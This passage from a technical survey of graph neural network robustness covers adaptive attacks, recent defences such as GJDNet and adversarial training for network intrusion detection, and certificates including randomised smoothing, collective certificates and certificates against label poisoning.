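Adversarial training without EvA's graphs still improved GPRGNN's accuracy under EvA by 14 points, so the benefit isn't limited to the attack used in training. However, the adversarially trained model's accuracy under EvA is about the same as the ordinary model's under PR-BCD. Changing the attack therefore affected measured robustness nearly as much as changing the defence. Training on graphs from EvA itself made models only slightly more robust.

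Soft-Median-GDC was also comparatively robust. EvA pushed many models below the graph-blind baseline with a budget of around 5%, but needed at least 20% to do the same to Soft-Median-GDC.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

New defences still appear with tests that give little evidence about the worst case. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that compares each neighbour's features with the target's in three ways and ignores neighbours whose similarity is unusually high or low for that target. It also pulls each class into a compact ball and can decline to label a node that falls outside every ball.

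Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against random edits, Nettack and a gradient attack called Min-Max, all of which are older than the defence. Under Min-Max, GJDNet was the most accurate of ten models on Cora, Citeseer and a graph of Amazon products. But the attack was weak, since changing 5% of the edges on Cora lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, from 83.25% to 82.52%.

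In the same comparison, SVD-GCN still labelled 81.8% of the nodes correctly with 5% of the edges changed. The adaptive attack of 2022 had lowered its accuracy to 9% on Cora-ML by changing the same share of edges. The two experiments used different graphs and setups, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points. Min-Max evidently failed to exploit a known and severe weakness in SVD-GCN, so its failure to break GJDNet is weak evidence that GJDNet has no such weakness. An attacker who knew about the new filter could look for false neighbours with an ordinary level of similarity, much as against Jaccard-GCN. Because the filter either keeps or drops each neighbour, a gradient attack would probably need a smoother substitute during the search, as the attack on SVD-GCN did.

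A larger improvement comes from computer security. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that looks for malicious traffic in a company's network. Each node is an endpoint, and each edge is a flow of traffic between two endpoints. The model classifies edges rather than nodes, labelling each flow as malicious or benign.

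The attacker controls a few machines inside the network and hides their malicious traffic by adding harmless connections to random machines. Without the attack, the ordinary detector found all 565 malicious flows from the Menti botnet in the test set. Under the attack, its detection rate averaged 0.027, or about 15 flows. Adversarial training raised that to 0.926, or about 523 flows, without worsening detection of unattacked traffic.

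This was the best result among 13 kinds of malicious traffic and three kinds of attack. The training method copies benign flows, moves their endpoints to nodes with very few connections, and adds the copies to the training data, rather than searching for the most damaging graph as the min–max method does. The copies closely resemble the attack in the test, which also adds benign flows.

The attacker in the experiment can't see the detector's predictions and doesn't adapt to the new training. Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that resemble its examples, and can give a false sense of robustness. Their result is good evidence of protection against attackers who add harmless connections at random. But the training examples use only poorly connected nodes, so an attacker who knew this might connect their machines to busy servers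 instead.

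## Proving that no permitted edit changes a prediction

SVD-GCN withstood attacks designed for other models but failed against one designed for it. A failed attack shows only that one search found no edit that changes the prediction. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to change exactly ten pairs of nodes in Cora-ML, and no attack can test more than a tiny share of them. A certificate covers them all without checking each one, because it proves a limit on how far any permitted edit can move the model's scores.

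### Certified accuracy

The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly and for which a certificate holds:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G, v) = c_v \text{ and a certificate covers } v \text{ on all of } \Phi(G)\big]$$

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 accounts correctly. Attacks flip 20 of those 80 predictions, and certificates prove that no permitted edit can change another 35. The true robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 25 correct predictions may or may not be robust.

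Many papers instead report the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose prediction provably stays the same, whether it is right or wrong.

Certified accuracy also needs a baseline. Edge edits can't affect a network that ignores the graph, so *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* treats any certified accuracy against such edits as trivial if it is below that network's ordinary accuracy.

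### Bounding the worst margin under feature edits

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* certifies a GCN against edits to the features, with the edges and weights fixed. Every step except ReLU is then a multiplication by known numbers. The method replaces ReLU with a looser but simpler approximation.

For each hidden value $x$, it first computes a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on what the permitted edits can produce. If $l$ is positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if $u$ is negative, the output is zero. If $x$ could have either sign, the method lets the output $y$ be any number that satisfies

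$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

These three lines form a triangle that contains the true output and many false ones. The method also lets a feature take any value between 0 and 1. Finding the lowest margin then becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Because the program searches a larger set that includes every permitted edit, the lowest margin it finds can't be higher than the true worst margin. If that margin is positive, no permitted edit changes the prediction.

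A node may be robust even if the method fails to certify it. Suppose the margin is $0.4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The true margin never falls below 0.4, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is always at least as large as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. But at $x = 0$ the triangles allow an output of 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and 0.5 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This gives a margin of −0.1, so the method can't certify the node.

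*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) also certifies GCNs against feature edits, and aims to give tight upper and lower bounds on a node's robustness. The gap between the bounds is the range in which the method cannot determine whether the node is robust.

### Edge edits in models based on PageRank

Edge edits are harder to certify, because they change the weights $\hat{A}$ in every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided this difficulty in 2019 by choosing a model in which the edges enter only once. The model computes class scores $H$ for each node from its own features, then averages them over the graph. The weights come from personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at the target, follows a random link with probability 0.85 at each step, and otherwise jumps back to the target. The weight $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time that a walker who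 starts at $v$ spends at $u$. The margin between the true class and another class $c$ is

$$m_c(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\, s_u \qquad \text{with } s_u = H_{u,c_v} - H_{u,c}$$

It is therefore the walker's average reward, if visiting node $u$ pays $s_u$. The attacker wants to rearrange the links so that the walker earns as little as possible. This is a known type of problem, a Markov decision process, and it has an exact solution when each node has its own budget. Write $V_v$ for the total reward the walker expects from $v$ onwards, before the next jump:

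$$V_v = s_v + 0.85 \times (\text{average of } V_u \text{ over the nodes that } v \text{ links to})$$

The margin is $0.15\,V_v$. The algorithm computes $V$ for every node. At each node, it then makes the link changes that lower the node's $V$ the most, up to the node's budget. It repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Links have a direction in this model. Suppose the target has $s = 1$ and links to two friends. After the worst edits to everyone else's links, each friend has $V = 4$ and the worst strangers have $V = -6$, and none of them can reach the target. If the attacker can only add links, two new links to strangers lower the average to $(8 - 12)/4 = -1$ and the target's $V$ to 0.15, so the predicted label stays the same. A third link lowers the average to −2 and $V$ to −0.7, which changes the label. The prediction is therefore provably robust for a budget of two links per node and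 provably not robust for three.

The worst links at a node don't depend on how the walker reached it, so the same altered graph is the worst for every target. The algorithm therefore needs only one run for each pair of classes to certify all nodes. With 10,000 fragile edges, it finished in a few iterations, which took a few seconds.

This argument fails under a global budget. An edit at one node leaves one fewer for the other nodes, so the best choice depends on how often the walker visits each node. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Bojchevski and Günnemann relax it to a linear program that gives a lower bound on the margin. That bound can be negative when the true margin is positive, so some cases are again left undecided.

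Their experiments certified many more nodes when the attacker could only delete links. Nodes whose two-hop neighbourhood mostly shared their class were the most robust. Making the walker jump back more often also increased robustness, while lowering accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Training the model to raise its worst-case margin increased the share of certified nodes by around 13%, and on Citeseer the F1 score rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to attack budgets that count adding a link and deleting one differently, which partly answers Günnemann's objection to counting all edits equally.

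The certificate doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN. For message-passing networks, some recent programs use exact search to look for the worst edge edits. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* handles networks that take sums, averages or maxima over neighbours. Its tests used hidden layers of 32 values and limited the search to 300 seconds per node. If the search runs out of time, the node's robustness remains undecided.

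### A vote over randomly altered graphs

Randomised smoothing works for any GNN, because it uses only the model's predictions. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to graphs. The method alters the graph at random many times, runs the GNN on each version, and takes a vote:

$$g(G, v) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(\phi(G), v) = c\big]$$

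where $\phi(G)$ is a random alteration of $G$. The guarantee applies to the vote $g$, not to the original model $f$.

Suppose $\phi$ deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and adds none, and class A wins 95% of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker adds $r$ edges. With probability $0.9^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is a random version of the clean graph, on which A wins 95% of the time. Even if A loses every other vote, its share is at least

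$$0.95 \times 0.9^r$$

For $r = 6$ this is 0.505, so A keeps its majority wherever the attacker puts the six edges. For $r = 7$ it is 0.454, so the proof fails.

The same vote gives a certificate that covers 21 deletions but only six additions. If the attacker deletes $r$ edges, the random deletion would have removed those edges from the clean graph anyway with probability $0.9^r$. In the worst case, all of the 5% of votes that A lost came from draws that removed them. The share of votes against A on the attacked graph is then at most $0.05 / 0.9^r$, which is 46% for $r = 21$ and 51% for $r = 22$.

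A certificate against deletions is useful if the company suspects that someone has already added false links. Deleting those links would recover the clean graph, so a certificate for 21 deletions guarantees the same prediction on the clean graph if there are at most 21 false links. The attacker can respond with edits that reduce the number of nodes that can be certified, as *EvA* does.

The guarantee also covers edits that should change the label. In the earlier log-odds example, four new links were enough to make the other class more likely, so a certificate for six added links would prove that the model is over-robust on such a node.

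### What the random deletions cost

Deleting 90% of the edges leaves the GNN with little information about a paper's neighbors. A paper with six links, about the average in Cora-ML, loses all of them in 53% of the random graphs. In those votes, the GNN can use only the paper's own features, like a network that ignores the graph.

Deleting fewer edges preserves more of the graph but weakens the proof. If A's share stayed at 95%, the proof would cover only one added edge at a deletion probability of 0.6, but 63 at 0.99. But at 0.99, the paper with six links would have no neighbours in 94% of the votes, so the smoothed model would make little use of the graph. Bojchevski and colleagues found that adding more noise to the edges lowered accuracy, even though they trained the model on noisy graphs. Adding noise to the features slightly improved accuracy.

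Adding random edges damages the graph even more. Flipping the link status of each pair of nodes in Cora-ML with a probability of 1% would give every node about 28 false links. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for adding and deleting. Separate probabilities also help with features, since most papers contain few of the possible words. When the noise added and deleted words at the same rate, the method certified an average of 2.0 feature edits per node. When the probability was 1% for adding a word and 80% for deleting one, it certified an average of 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions.

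The 95% in the example is also an estimate, because nobody can run the model on every possible random graph. Suppose A wins 950 of 1,000 votes. The true share could be lower. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to allow for this, gives a lower limit of about 93% at 99% confidence. Since $0.93 \times 0.9^6 = 0.494$, the certificate covers only five added edges. With a million votes, the lower limit is about 94.95%, and the certificate covers six again.

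Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random graphs and a 99% confidence level. Certifying all test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. The 1% risk applies to each node separately, so among 2,000 certified nodes the estimate could be too high for about 20. The proofs for those nodes would be invalid, though an attacker still might not be able to change their predictions.

In a test on 50 Cora-ML nodes, smoothing certified far more of them against edge deletions than the PageRank certificate with a global budget. The comparison isn't quite fair, because smoothing certifies the vote and the PageRank method certifies the original model. Smoothing did slightly better than the relaxed GCN on feature deletions and worse on feature additions. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to edge edits.

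### Many nodes under one altered graph

The methods so far certify one node at a time. Counting the certified nodes can underestimate how many labels survive a global attack, because it assumes the attacker can use a different altered graph for each node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) combines the single-node certificates and requires all nodes to share one altered graph.

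Suppose 100 accounts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and the certificate for each covers up to two edits in its own neighbourhood. With a global budget of ten edits, a simple count that checks each account separately certifies none of them, because all ten edits could fall in any one neighbourhood. But changing a prediction takes at least three edits in that account's neighbourhood, so the attacker can change at most three predictions and at least 97 hold.

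In general, let $b_u$ be the number of feature edits at node $u$, and let $\psi_{vu}$ be 1 if $u$ lies in the receptive field of $v$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p_v$ be the smallest number of edits that the certificate for $v$ doesn't cover. The attacker solves

$$\max_{b,\,t} \; \sum_v t_v \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_u \psi_{vu}\, b_u \ge p_v t_v \;\text{ for every } v, \qquad \sum_u b_u \le \Delta$$

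where $t_v$ is 1 if the certificate for $v$ no longer applies. All other predictions are safe. For speed, Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions of an edit. This gives the attacker more freedom, so the guarantee stays valid but may cover fewer nodes.

For a smoothed GCN on Citeseer, the average certified budget rose from 7 feature deletions to 352. For feature additions, starting from the relaxed GCN certificate, it rose from 17 to 971. These budgets are for the whole graph, so the result doesn't mean that a single paper can lose 352 words. Citeseer has 2,110 papers, so 352 deletions is about one for every six. The certificate gives the number of safe predictions without identifying them, because the attacker chooses which ones to attack.

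The method relies on distant edits having no effect, so it fails when the attacker can add edges. One new edge can bring any node into a target's receptive field, and every edit could then affect every prediction. The gains are therefore limited to feature edits and edge deletions, but most of the harmful edits Metattack found were insertions.

### Poisoned features and labels in very wide networks

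A certificate against poisoning must cover every model that training could produce from a permitted dataset. Nobody has a usable formula for how an ordinary GCN's weights depend on the data, but the neural tangent kernel provides one for networks with extremely wide hidden layers. The kernel measures how similarly the network processes two nodes, and training such a network behaves like a much simpler method that compares nodes by this similarity. Bissessur and colleagues used this kernel to choose false labels.

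*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the kernel in a support vector machine, a classifier whose optimal solution satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities. Adding these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints replaces the inner training problem. The result is a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. This method provided the first certificate for node classification against poisoned features and backdoors.

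*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* applies the approach to false labels. It cites an attack in which a single false label reduced a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Its certificate, LabelCert, is exact, so it always determines whether false labels can change a prediction. It can certify one node or the whole test set together.

The exactness holds only for infinitely wide networks, whereas Kipf and Welling's GCN had 16 hidden values. The programs are also slow to solve. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, LabelCert is practical only with two classes and 20 to 40 known labels.

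### Splitting the training data

The same 2026 paper proposes ST-GPA, which does not require analysing the training. It divides the known labels among $k$ separate models, which then vote. Each label goes to only one model, so a false label can change at most one vote. Suppose 80 models vote on an account, 60 for "fake" and 20 for "genuine". With 19 false labels, the worst possible result is 41 to 39, and the prediction is still "fake". For edge edits, ST-GPA divides the edges in the same way.

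The assignment depends only on the nodes' features, so the proof assumes that the attacker can't edit those. The proof works for any GNN of any width.

This is difficult on graphs because they have few labels and edges to divide among the models. With 80 models on Cora-ML, each gets about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote is about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the data. With more than 50 models, each gets so few edges that almost no graph structure remains.

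ST-GPA fills in each model's missing labels and edges with guesses. Each model spreads its few labels along the edges, trains a GNN on the result, and adds the most confident predictions as new labels. To replace missing edges, it links nodes that it confidently places in the same class. No model uses another's data, so each edit still affects only one vote. The method raised accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most tests. But the guesses rely on homophily. On synthetic graphs, the method helped only when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

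The label certificate also runs on the much larger OGB-arXiv, but the edge certificate doesn't scale that far because adding the missing edges takes too much computation. A certificate against false labels and false edges together gave useful results on Pubmed, but on the smaller graphs it could hardly cover a single edit.

### Certified figures next to attacks

For false labels, the budgets of attacks and certificates can be matched, although the experiments differ. The table shows accuracy in percent on Cora-ML.

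| Known labels changed | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GCN under attack, seven classes (Bissessur and colleagues) | 76.8 | 64.7 |
| Certified, LabelCert, two classes | 68.7 | 32.6 |
| Certified, ST-GPA, two classes | 66.5 | 36.2 |

The certified accuracies at 5% look respectable, though ST-GPA's varied by about 18 points between runs. At 10%, a certified accuracy of 36% is below a trivial baseline. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer can be right at least half the time, and no false label can change its answer.

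On the full version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA used 80 models and 843 known labels. A vote among 80 models can withstand at most 40 false labels, just under 5% of the known labels, so this setup cannot certify any prediction at either budget in the table.

In 2019, Metattack's 399 edge changes left a GCN with 75.5% accuracy on Cora-ML. ST-GPA used 800 models for edge edits, so it can cover that many changes only for nodes on which at least 799 of the models agree. Its accuracy is also only slightly above the baseline even with no edits. The vote was about 76% accurate in a comparison of three kinds of GNN, and a graph-blind network reaches 74.0% on Cora-ML without using any edges. This is still progress, because PGNNCert, a 2025 certificate that also splits the graph, stayed below the graph-blind network on every dataset in the same paper's tests.

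The true robustness of the vote may be much higher than its certificate guarantees. In the paper's experiments, edges that Meta-PGD had chosen to harm an ordinary GCN hardly changed the vote's accuracy. But this attack wasn't adaptive. An adaptive attack would have to account for how the edges are divided and differentiate through the training of hundreds of models, and nobody has yet built one.
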